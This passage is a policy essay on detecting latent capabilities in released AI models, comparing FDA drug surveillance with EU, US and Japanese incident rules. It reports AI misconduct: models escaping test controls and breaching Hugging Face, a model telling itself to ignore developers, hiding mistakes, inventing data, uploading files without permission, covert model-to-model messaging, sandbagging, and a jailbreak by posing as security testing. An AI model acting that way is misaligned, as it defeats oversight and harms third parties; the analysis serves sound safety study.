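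In 2007 the US Congress ordered the FDA to set up such a system for medicines. The agency built Sentinel, which relies mainly on health insurance records. By April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). If a patient fills a prescription and later goes into hospital, the insurer has a record of both, even if nobody suspected a connection. It also has records of patients who took the drug and stayed well, so analysts can tell how many people took it, which they can't learn from spontaneous reports.

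Insurers keep control of their own data. Each one converts its records into a common format, and the operations centre sends every insurer the same program. The insurers run it themselves and return only summary results, which the centre combines.

Sentinel also affects what the FDA can demand from drug companies. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), the agency can require a company to study a known serious risk, a signal of one, or an unexpected risk that existing data suggest is possible. The FDA must first find that adverse event reports and Sentinel's main analysis system would not be enough. To require a clinical trial, in which researchers decide who gets the drug, it must also find that other kinds of study would not be enough. The company must then give a timetable and report its progress.

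By the end of 2024, the FDA had judged Sentinel sufficient to assess 26 serious risks linked to 11 drugs, and had finished 16 of those assessments. Other questions need different evidence. For example, an animal study may be the only way to find out whether a drug causes cancer.

### The bleeding reports about dabigatran

Dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, is a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010. Like the much older drug warfarin, it prevents strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. The FDA soon received many reports of bleeding in patients taking it. In December 2011 the FDA announced that it was checking the reports for wrong doses and drug interactions with the manufacturer's help, and using a pilot version of Sentinel to compare dabigatran with warfarin.

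FDA's *Update on the risk for serious bleeding events with the anticoagulant Pradaxa* (2012) explains that comparing the number of bleeding reports for dabigatran (Pradaxa) and warfarin would have been misleading. The reports made dabigatran look more dangerous, but doctors had known for years that warfarin causes bleeding, so they probably reported fewer of its cases. The analysts instead looked at insurance records of people with an irregular heartbeat who had just started one of the two drugs. Bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as frequent among the warfarin patients, suggesting that warfarin was the more dangerous drug.

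However, the analysts hadn't adjusted for differences in age or other illnesses. The FDA (2014) adjusted for both in a study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over. Patients on dabigatran had 66% less bleeding in the brain than those on warfarin, and fewer strokes and deaths, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The FDA thought the earlier analysis might not have shown this increase in gut bleeding because it included younger patients. It left its recommendations unchanged.

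Analysts could therefore use usage records to answer a question that they could not answer from reports, but only on the second attempt. AI developers could make the same mistake as the first analysts. If security professionals prefer one model, its logs will contain more successful hacking than another model's, even if the two models are equally good at it.

### Searching without a suspicion

The dabigatran analysts knew what they were looking for, but Sentinel can also run "hypothesis-free" searches. Software called TreeScan checks a drug against a huge range of diagnoses and flags any that are unusually common among people taking the drug. In 2022 the FDA tried this on three medicines, leaving out cancers and pregnancy outcomes. For the diabetes drug semaglutide, TreeScan flagged nausea, a known side effect, but also obesity and sleep apnoea, which many patients probably already had.

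The FDA has since made these searches routine for some widely used new drugs. Two produced alerts that it considered worth a formal review, and it closed both at the preliminary stage. The other results have so far mostly matched what was known from clinical trials, even though the searches draw on more than 100 million people's records. The drugs may have had few undiscovered harms, but these results should still lower expectations of what a similar search of AI logs would find.

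### Finding patterns in conversations

Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns in conversations with Claude without showing analysts the conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see only groups with enough conversations and enough different users. In one early case, Clio revealed a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, and the coordination became visible only when Clio grouped them.

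OpenAI researchers have published a similar aggregate study of how people use ChatGPT. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a different approach, in which the company keeps the results internal and relies on other privacy safeguards.

Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity, which seriously limits the search for latent capabilities. If a tool sampled a million conversations and showed only groups of at least 1,000, an ability that appeared in 3 out of 10,000 conversations would produce about 300 examples, and the tool would hide them or merge them into a broader group. Users as a whole would still encounter the ability very often.

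These tools are also better at showing what people ask for than whether the model succeeds. In April 2025, a tool like Clio could have shown OpenAI a sudden increase in requests to identify where photographs were taken. It could not have measured how often o3 was right, because most users probably never told the model the correct answer. OpenAI would have had to notice the increase and then run its own test. Clio's developers also acknowledge that they can't be sure what users intend, and that patterns in Claude's use may not hold for other models.

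An ability can also be hard to see because it is spread across different tasks. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital where one model summarises patients' stays, writes notes during consultations and prepares discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in the output of each task, but too rarely for any one task to look suspicious. Someone who combines the cases can see that the errors happen when the input is too long.

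A hypothetical example shows how much combining tasks can help. If three tasks each normally produce two such errors a month and one month each produces five, the chance of at least five is about 5% for any one task. The chance of at least 15 across all three, where six would be expected, is about 1 in 700.

The same method could work for unexpected successes. A model that deciphers a smudged pharmacy label, a faded will and a coded letter may be using the same ability each time. But someone has to decide which tasks belong together, and Kellogg and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete list of capabilities. They proposed the approach for health care and have not tested it.

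### Developers' reports on misuse

Developers also look for customers who break their rules. An investigation starts when a program flags suspicious conversations or a victim complains. Investigators then read the account's activity and look for other accounts with the same payment details, IP addresses or prompts. They close the accounts and may warn the victims, and some companies publish a report on the case.

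In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got the model to comply by presenting their requests as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, though the model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

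A report like this shows what a model can do for skilled, motivated people using their own software, which is difficult to reproduce in a test. It also describes failures that users might leave out when boasting about their results. But it can't show how common such misuse is, because the developer sees only activity on its own service, detects only some of the misuse there and chooses which cases to publish. It probably under-represents careful criminals. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information about how developers respond to policy violations, and other work warning that organisations may lack the expertise to recognise attacks involving AI.

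### Retesting released models on a schedule

A developer can also keep retesting a released model with elicitation methods developed since its release. It needs to keep the released version unchanged, along with the original tasks, settings and tools. In each round, it runs the tasks twice, once with the original method and once with the best new one.

Suppose a model solved 10 of 100 tasks at release. Six months later, it solves 11 with the original method and 38 with a new set of tools. The score of 11 shows that the model and the test have hardly changed, so the extra successes come from the tools. If the original method had also produced 38 successes, somebody might have altered the model, or, if it can search the web, the answers might have appeared online.

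Changing the test method can reveal a capability that other methods miss. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found the old OpenBSD flaw only when testers had it examine less code at a time.

The best interval between tests depends on how quickly new methods appear and how much each round costs. If a new method is equally likely to appear at any time, a developer that tests every six months will try it after an average of three months. Monthly testing cuts the average delay to about two weeks but costs six times as much. A developer could also test whenever someone publishes an important technique or a signal arrives. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether developers should retest on a schedule or in response to events, and a paper that Rao and colleagues cite raises the question of when retesting should stop. Stopping when a better model comes out would be risky if many people still use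 the old one.

Someone also has to act on the results. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care uses for its medical AI. Under this framework, plans specify in advance what staff will measure, when they will review it, who is responsible and what that person will do if the figures change. A retesting plan could similarly specify who must be told if a model passes a particular hacking test.

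Retesting doesn't expose users' conversations, which is a big advantage over searching logs. But it covers only the abilities on the developer's list, and a model that underperforms when a prompt looks like a test may do so in every round.

### Letting a model write the tests

Human experts can add tasks to the list, but writing questions that challenge the best models can cost hundreds or even thousands of dollars each. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, had one model write tests for another. The method has three steps:

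1. The researchers choose a subject, such as legal reasoning. They give the target model an existing set of questions and save its answers and written reasoning.
2. A second model, the profiler, studies the results, guesses where the target is weak and writes new questions to check. Software keeps the questions that the target gets wrong, after filtering out faulty or repetitive ones.
3. Software groups the remaining questions and describes each group in a sentence. Each description is a "task".

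Brown and colleagues found hundreds of such tasks, whereas earlier methods typically found fewer than ten. OpenAI's o3-mini tended to accept falsehoods repeated in the question and struggled with legal questions that relied heavily on hypotheticals. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 overestimated the connection between quantum computing and human-level AI. In a test with 50 harmful requests, the method got past Sonnet 3.5's safeguards on 16, compared with 6 for an established method.

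How much the method found depended heavily on the profiler. In one experiment, the researchers scored how badly the target model's forecasts broke the rules of probability. For example, a model that gives one event a 50% chance, and a second event a 40% chance if the first happens, should give a 20% chance to both happening.

| Target model | Inconsistency found by Llama-3.1-70B | Inconsistency found by DeepSeek-R1 |
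|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The stronger profiler, DeepSeek-R1, found nearly twice as much inconsistency in the same targets. If a search finds no problems, the profiler may just have been too weak, so repeating an old search with a new profiler could be worthwhile. Seeing the target's written reasoning helped the profiler write harder legal questions, but it generally didn't help with questions about politeness or common misconceptions.

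Questions written for one model were often useful for testing others. If a strong model failed a question, weaker models usually failed it too, although o1-mini was an exception in forecasting. A developer could therefore easily check its own model for weaknesses found in a rival's.

The method's main drawback for finding latent capabilities is that it looks for failures. It discards every question the target answers correctly, and those could include evidence of an ability nobody knew about. It also starts from a subject a person chose, so a search that starts with contracts is unlikely to reach Napoleonic ciphers.

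Brown and colleagues rank tasks by how poorly a model's general performance predicts its result, which brings up tasks that a weak model can do and a stronger one can't. A developer could probably reverse the method to look for surprising successes, such as a task that only one model can do. The profiler would need to invent problems with answers it could check. Ciphers would suit this well, because encrypting a known message is much easier than breaking the code. Checking persuasive writing might take an experiment with people, and checking biological advice might take a laboratory experiment.

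### What NIST found missing

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out what makes AI systems hard to monitor after release. Several of the problems they describe would also make latent capabilities harder to notice.

| Problem | What practitioners and researchers described | Effect on the search for latent capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed standards | People are often unsure what to measure, or what to do when they see something odd | Two companies may see the same surprise and only one may record it |
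| Poor sharing of information | Developers may not know how a model is used inside a customer's product unless the customer tells them | A discovery may never leave the company that made it |
| No clear baselines | People asked whether anyone had recorded initial performance, and how large a change should lead to action | Nobody can show that an ability was unknown at release |
| Few known right answers | In live use, correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never become available | A success may look like any other answer |
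| Scattered logs | Different parts of a system keep separate records | Investigators may not be able to tell whether the model or a tool did the work |
| Weak incentives | Companies gain little from publishing unfavourable information | Staff may find a troubling ability and keep quiet |

These are concerns people raised, and the report doesn't measure how common or serious each one is. Its literature review ended in June 2025, so it may miss more recent solutions.

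NIST divides monitoring into six categories, which cover whether a system works as intended, stays available, serves its users well, resists attack, obeys the rules and benefits society. A harmless new ability, such as reading old ciphers, doesn't clearly belong to any of them, so a company could assign a team to each category and still have nobody responsible for noticing it.

### Privacy and conversations that nobody keeps

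People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and work, so searching their conversations can do harm even when done for a good purpose. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify the person using it.

When dangerous conversations are rare, even an accurate screening program can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with a model, and one in a million reveals a dangerous ability. A program that catches 90% of those but also flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag 900 revealing conversations a day, along with about a million false alarms. Having people read them all would be expensive and would expose a million private conversations a day. A second automated check would help if it made different mistakes from the first.

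Developers can't search some conversations because they let certain business customers choose terms under which their prompts and answers are not stored. Other contracts, and privacy law, may prevent a company from sharing the records it does keep. Missing conversations can make the stored logs unrepresentative if the customers who opt out of storage use the model in unusual ways. For example, if those customers accounted for 20% of all sessions but 80% of those in which the model works for hours with tools, the logs would cover 80% of all sessions but only 20% of the long ones, where an unknown ability may be most likely to appear.

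Following Sentinel's example, a developer could partly solve this problem by sending its large customers a program to run on their own records and asking for only the totals. This would require a common format for logs, and customers would need a reason to take part. Very small totals could still identify someone, so the program would have to hide them, which would again make rare abilities harder to detect. If neither side keeps records, the developer could classify each conversation as it happens and save only a count.

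Developers can search stored transcripts to answer questions they think of later, which they can't do if they kept only counts. When Anthropic learned that it had missed one of its models' break-ins, it was able to search again because it still had the transcripts. If it had kept only a daily count of suspicious events, it would have had no record of the missed case. Keeping transcripts matters more for latent capabilities than for ordinary misuse because, by definition, nobody knew what to count at the time.

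Grouping conversations automatically and showing analysts only large groups is the easiest approach to justify, because it reveals little about any one person. Reading individual conversations is harder to justify without evidence of serious harm. The hardest choice is how long to keep conversations. Longer storage allows more searches, but it also exposes more conversations to thieves, courts and curious employees.

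### Models that anyone can copy

Methods that depend on logs don't work well for open-weight models, because the developer has no logs of their use. Users can also alter the models, and a participant in one of the NIST workshops pointed out that nobody can take them back.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another. The worm could change its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more worrying than the cases that summer in which AI companies' models broke out of security tests. The companies could search their own records for similar break-outs, but if someone released a worm like this, no AI developer would have logs of it.

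Matias and Zhang wrote an October 2026 memo to New York State in response to its new law on the most advanced AI models. They want independent incident reporting that also covers open-weight models and agents, and make five arguments:

- The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to an agent's risk. Its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it would be better criteria.
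- Developers often can't see incidents involving open-weight models, so reports should come from the whole supply chain that puts a model into use.
- Reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and science has no reliable way to minimise this.
- Without standards for reporting and analysing incidents, efforts at transparency will be unreliable.
- Some companies have reasons to avoid reporting, so the state should make reporting cheaper and set strong rules on conflicts of interest.

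The supply-chain argument is the most useful one for open-weight models. A company that hosts a model, or builds a product with it, may have the logs that the developer lacks. Requiring these companies to report would fill part of the gap, although someone who runs a model at home for criminal purposes would still report nothing. The first argument fits what is known about enhancements, since a cheap tool can give a small model abilities that we wouldn't expect from the computation used to train it. The third is harder to assess because some models have misled testers, as o3 did when it sandbagged, but we don't know from this how often open-weight models do so.

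When logs are unavailable, researchers can still see the download counts published by websites that distribute models. These counts give a rough idea of interest but, like the GitHub stars in the deepfake study, are a poor measure of actual use.

The same websites host derivative models, which people made by further training or altering the original. Researchers can test these for new abilities. If they choose 300 derivatives at random and none can do a certain task, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share that can. For a model with 50,000 derivatives, as many as 500 could still have the ability. It would make sense to test the most popular ones first and then sample the rest. Researchers would not be able to test versions that people never publish.

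Agent tools, the software that lets models act, are another source of information. Matias and Zhang report that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of these tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded tools were meant to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer. Researchers could watch for popular new tools and test them with older open-weight models to see what each combination can do. A tool's download page won't show which models people connect to it.

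Retesting is easier for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone with the original file can test the same model years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed version at any time. But if researchers find a dangerous ability in an old open-weight model, they can't stop people from using it, so a private warning to those at risk matters more than for a closed model.

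## What developers must do after release under current rules

Developers usually search their logs or retest old models by choice. The European Union (EU) has made some monitoring compulsory and set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The EU deadlines start only once something has gone wrong, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability before anyone has been hurt has no incident to report, although it may have to reassess the model's risks.

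### European rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates systems and models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is a component inside it. A system counts as high-risk if it is meant for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market.

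The provider must monitor the system for as long as it is in use. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance, including data from customers. The purpose of this monitoring is narrow. It checks that the system still meets the Act's requirements on problems such as bias, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. A company could monitor a recruitment program conscientiously and never learn that the program can also guess applicants' illnesses from the gaps in their careers.

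The provider must also report serious incidents. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists the harms that qualify:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Discovering a new ability is not on the list of events that developers must report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. But someone has to be harmed before the first report is made, so the warning can only help protect people from later harm.

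According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause until it has told the authorities. This helps preserve the version an investigator would need to retest.

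These duties have probably had little effect so far. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules defining high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement is limited to one chapter of the Act, and Articles 72 and 73 are in another. Those two articles therefore seem to have applied since August 2026, but the definition of the systems they cover will not be in force until December 2027.

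Some of the authorities that should receive the reports don't exist yet either. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July amendments, found that only a few member states had told the Commission whom to contact, about a year after the deadline for appointing authorities. The Commission also had not published its final guidance on Article 73, which was due in August 2025.

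High-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date get a further exemption. The Act's duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to latent capabilities, which can be discovered without any change in design. Suppose users discover in 2029 that a recruitment program sold since 2026 can do something dangerous. If nobody has changed the program's design, its provider would have no duty under Article 73, even if the capability then caused a serious incident.

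### European rules for the most advanced models

The rules for general-purpose models matter more here, and the Omnibus did not postpone them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning that harm could spread widely through the many products built on the model. The European Commission expects these rules to apply to only a few companies.

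Article 55 requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market then. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the later deadline applies to it if it counts as a model with systemic risk.

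Article 55 sets no time limit in days. The limits come from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but following it is not conclusive proof. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the document, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories.

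| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The provider | The provider | Providers of such models that have signed |
| What triggers a report | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | A serious incident | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach, to which the model contributed or probably contributed |
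| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | The national authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
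| Penalty | National penalties, or fines from the AI Office | Fines from the Commission | None in the code itself |
| A dangerous ability that has done no harm | No report | No incident report, but the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks | No incident report, but possibly a new risk assessment |

A signatory's first report on an incident must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model's involvement, but the company can add its analysis of the cause later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

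The AI Office also supervises many systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot run by the company that trained it. Providers report incidents involving high-risk systems of this kind to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. The office can fine a provider for breaking the rules. If the provider defies a formal order for information or refuses an inspection, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The office can also order a provider to keep its data, which could preserve transcripts that investigators need.

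### When a discovery reopens the risk assessment

Before releasing a model, a signatory of the code must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. If the signatory later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation, it must assess the risks again and update the report, even if no one has been harmed.

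Samwald and colleagues' examples of reasons for an update cover all four ways a developer can miss an ability, though they don't use the term "latent capability".

| What the developer missed | Matching reason for an update |
|---|---|
| Unelicited ability | Something suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, such as the arrival of much better testing methods |
| Enhancement-dependent ability | The model's capabilities have changed because it has more tools, further training or more computation for each answer |
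| Rare behaviour | A serious incident or a near miss has occurred |
| Unnoticed use | People are using the model, or building it into products, in a materially different way |

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Under the code, a near miss is a reason to reassess the risks, but it has no reporting deadline of its own.

Suppose an outside researcher tells a signatory that its model can break into a common type of router, but nobody has yet used it to do so. The company has no incident to report, but it must consider whether the discovery undermines its case for having released the model. If the company assumed in its Model Report that the model could not carry out such attacks, the discovery probably does undermine that case, and the company has to repeat the assessment. If it already assumed that the model had strong hacking skills and relied on safeguards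 to prevent misuse, the discovery may change nothing. This is close to counting an ability as separate only if knowing about it would have changed someone's decision.

The company makes this judgement itself. It has less time pressure than after an incident, because it only has to finish the update within a "reasonable" time and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. If someone used the model to attack the routers and caused a serious breach, the company would have to send its first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. A cautious company might move just as fast in both cases.

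For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the Model Report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed since the last update. This exception makes sense if the company keeps retesting the model, but a company that has stopped testing will also find no changes to report.

The code requires signatories to monitor released models to gather information about their capabilities, behaviour and effects. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a set date or an increase in the number of users. They must allow a safety margin for abilities that their tests failed to draw out, similar to the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed.

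Many of the suggested monitoring methods resemble those used to monitor medicines. They include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving log analysis. Companies must consider these suggestions but need not adopt every one.

The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. This access lets evaluators show that the model has abilities its safeguards normally hide. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

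People outside the company and the AI Office may still hear little about a discovery. The company sends its full Model Report to the AI Office but publishes only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In the router example, the code's reporting rules would not guarantee a warning to the router's manufacturer.

### California, New York and Japan

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. Officials decided that a break-in by AI agents at another company did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Their decision shows that unauthorised access to another company's computers is not enough by itself, but it doesn't settle whether other discoveries would qualify.

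New York's RAISE Act targets critical harms from the most advanced models. According to Matias and Zhang, it defines these models by the money and computation spent on training, and formally designates the organisations that develop them. Those developers must have safety and security protocols, testing procedures, regular audits and reporting processes. The law also sets out when a developer should not deploy a model, and creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

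Matias and Zhang call the law an important step but think it doesn't let the state monitor growing capabilities effectively. Its threshold is particularly weak for enhancement-dependent abilities, which can grow without any rise in training costs.

Japan requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days, whether or not AI was involved. This rule produced the surge in reports in October 2026. If an attacker used a model to steal the data, the company that lost the data makes the first report, and it may not know that a model was involved. The model's developer may never hear about the case. The rule does not cover dangerous abilities that have not led to a leak.

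This rule has an advantage over a law aimed at developers because it also covers attacks by people running open-weight models on their own computers, which no developer could have seen.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped the controls meant to contain them during testing and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which the models gained access to the internet, exploited vulnerabilities and reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the incident the most severe of its kind that its models had caused.

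California and the EU had different rules for reporting the breach. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU.

It is less clear that EU law required this. Article 73 would not have applied even without the postponement, because agents in a company's own test are not a high-risk product on the European market. Article 55 applies if the breach was a serious incident. Of the harms that qualify, a violation of fundamental rights best fits the published facts, because the models reached private data, but "limited" access might not be enough. The code is clearer because it specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and OpenAI has signed it. If the breach was serious enough,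 OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved.

The breach happened during a test, which complicates the legal position. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page, which gives part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and development would normally include testing. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company testing an unreleased model could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. That argument would be harder for a signatory of the code, which has promised to report incidents throughout a model's life, including during development.

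OpenAI's decision to notify the EU doesn't settle whether it was required to, because a company that is unsure about its duty has good reason to notify anyway, especially once the story is public.

The incident also shows how much a harm-based trigger depends on luck. Imagine three versions of the same test, with the same models and the same hacking skills:

- The models find a way to attack an outside company, but the network blocks them. This is a near miss, and under the code the developer may have to reassess the risks, with no fixed deadline.
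- The models get into the company and cause a serious breach. The developer has five days to report it.
- The models get into a power company and cause a serious, irreversible disruption. The developer has two days.

The test reveals much the same ability in all three cases, and the differences come from the network and the target. Regulators can learn almost as much about what models can do from the blocked attack, which harmed nobody, as from the successful one.

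OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the breach happened because it lacked sufficient security controls and its models had advanced faster than it expected. The second explanation suggests that the breach revealed something about the models' abilities that OpenAI had not established. Many security experts put more weight on the lack of controls, and have said that basic ones could have prevented many of these incidents. Both explanations can be true, since weak controls are more likely to fail when developers underestimate the models they are trying to contain.

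Monitoring only customers' conversations would have missed both this breach and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, because they happened during tests. A released model can still show new abilities inside the company that made it, where testers may give it more freedom and computation than customers get. A reporting rule that covers only public use would leave out some of the most demanding uses.

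GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent break-ins from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. It sees this as evidence of important gaps in the reporting rules. The evidence is not conclusive, because regulators could have received confidential reports earlier. But even when a developer does report an incident, the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with competitors. GovAI proposes changing both and extending compulsory reporting to near misses.

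### Voluntary reports and outside auditors

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own process for disclosing misalignment, which it uses to describe models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. It published six cases at the same time:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
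- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models planned to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded material to public websites without asking the user, in order to get a citation or an image-search result.
- Models used an internal software store as a message board to exchange answers between separate training exercises.
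- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to a public site, although their instructions were to use only local files.

OpenAI found all six events during training or evaluation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it more closely* (2026). Based on the published facts, probably none of them was a serious incident under European law. The voluntary process therefore covers events that the compulsory rules do not.

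Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review, and can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers decide against disclosing it. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other companies, take longer and have no stated target. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as complex. Security and legal obligations can also delay publication.

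The oldest of the six cases dates from October 2025, so it took about 11 months to reach the public. The new targets should shorten such delays, but OpenAI decides which cases qualify and nobody outside the company can enforce the timetable. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the process was "internal and voluntary", though a step in the right direction.

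The new process's focus on misalignment is a bigger limit for detecting latent capabilities. A model that hides a mistake is misbehaving, but a model that writes a working attack program for a security researcher may be doing exactly what the researcher asked. If nobody at OpenAI knew the model could do that, the company has discovered an important capability without finding any misalignment, and the process is not designed for such discoveries.

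The US government has obtained broader promises. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

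The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have common standards to apply. If they get access to internal records, they could still check whether staff write down surprising test results and whether anyone acts on them. Incident reports can't replace this check, because an outsider who sees only the published cases can't tell which discoveries the company left out.

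## What post-release duties should look like

A drug company has to report a serious reaction as soon as someone suspects its medicine caused it. AI developers could take on similar duties, but a rule copied word for word from drug law would apply only after someone had suffered harm, as the European deadlines for AI incidents do.

### Urgent and periodic reports

US law sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious, unexpected drug reactions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* counts a reaction as serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it may need treatment to prevent one of these.

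AI developers could have 15 days, as drug makers do, to report an ability that could contribute to serious harm and goes beyond what they documented at release. The drug rule treats a reaction as unexpected even if it is only more specific than the one on the label. By that test, o3's ability to name the exact bar in a photograph was unexpected, since OpenAI had documented only that an earlier model could name the city. Someone would still have to judge whether that ability could contribute to serious harm. The AI rule would also require developers to publish the abilities they have confirmed, with scores, as a drug label lists known reactions.

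A packer or distributor named on a drug's label can send its reports to the manufacturer instead of the regulator, but must do so within five days. This arrangement would suit AI well, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model may be the first to see what the model does in that product.

Known or less serious reactions go into periodic reports, which US companies send every quarter for three years and then once a year. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires periodic reports to include sales figures, an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine, and an evaluation of its benefits and risks. The EU is replacing its medicines law, but EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028.

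Periodic reports on AI would be worthwhile for the usage figures alone, since nobody can calculate a rate without them. But the schedule used for drugs is too slow, because an annual report might describe a model the developer has already replaced. Monthly usage figures and a full quarterly report would be more useful. The report should also list the tests the developer has run, so that a company that has stopped testing can't simply claim that nothing has changed.

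### Plans, studies and a person in charge

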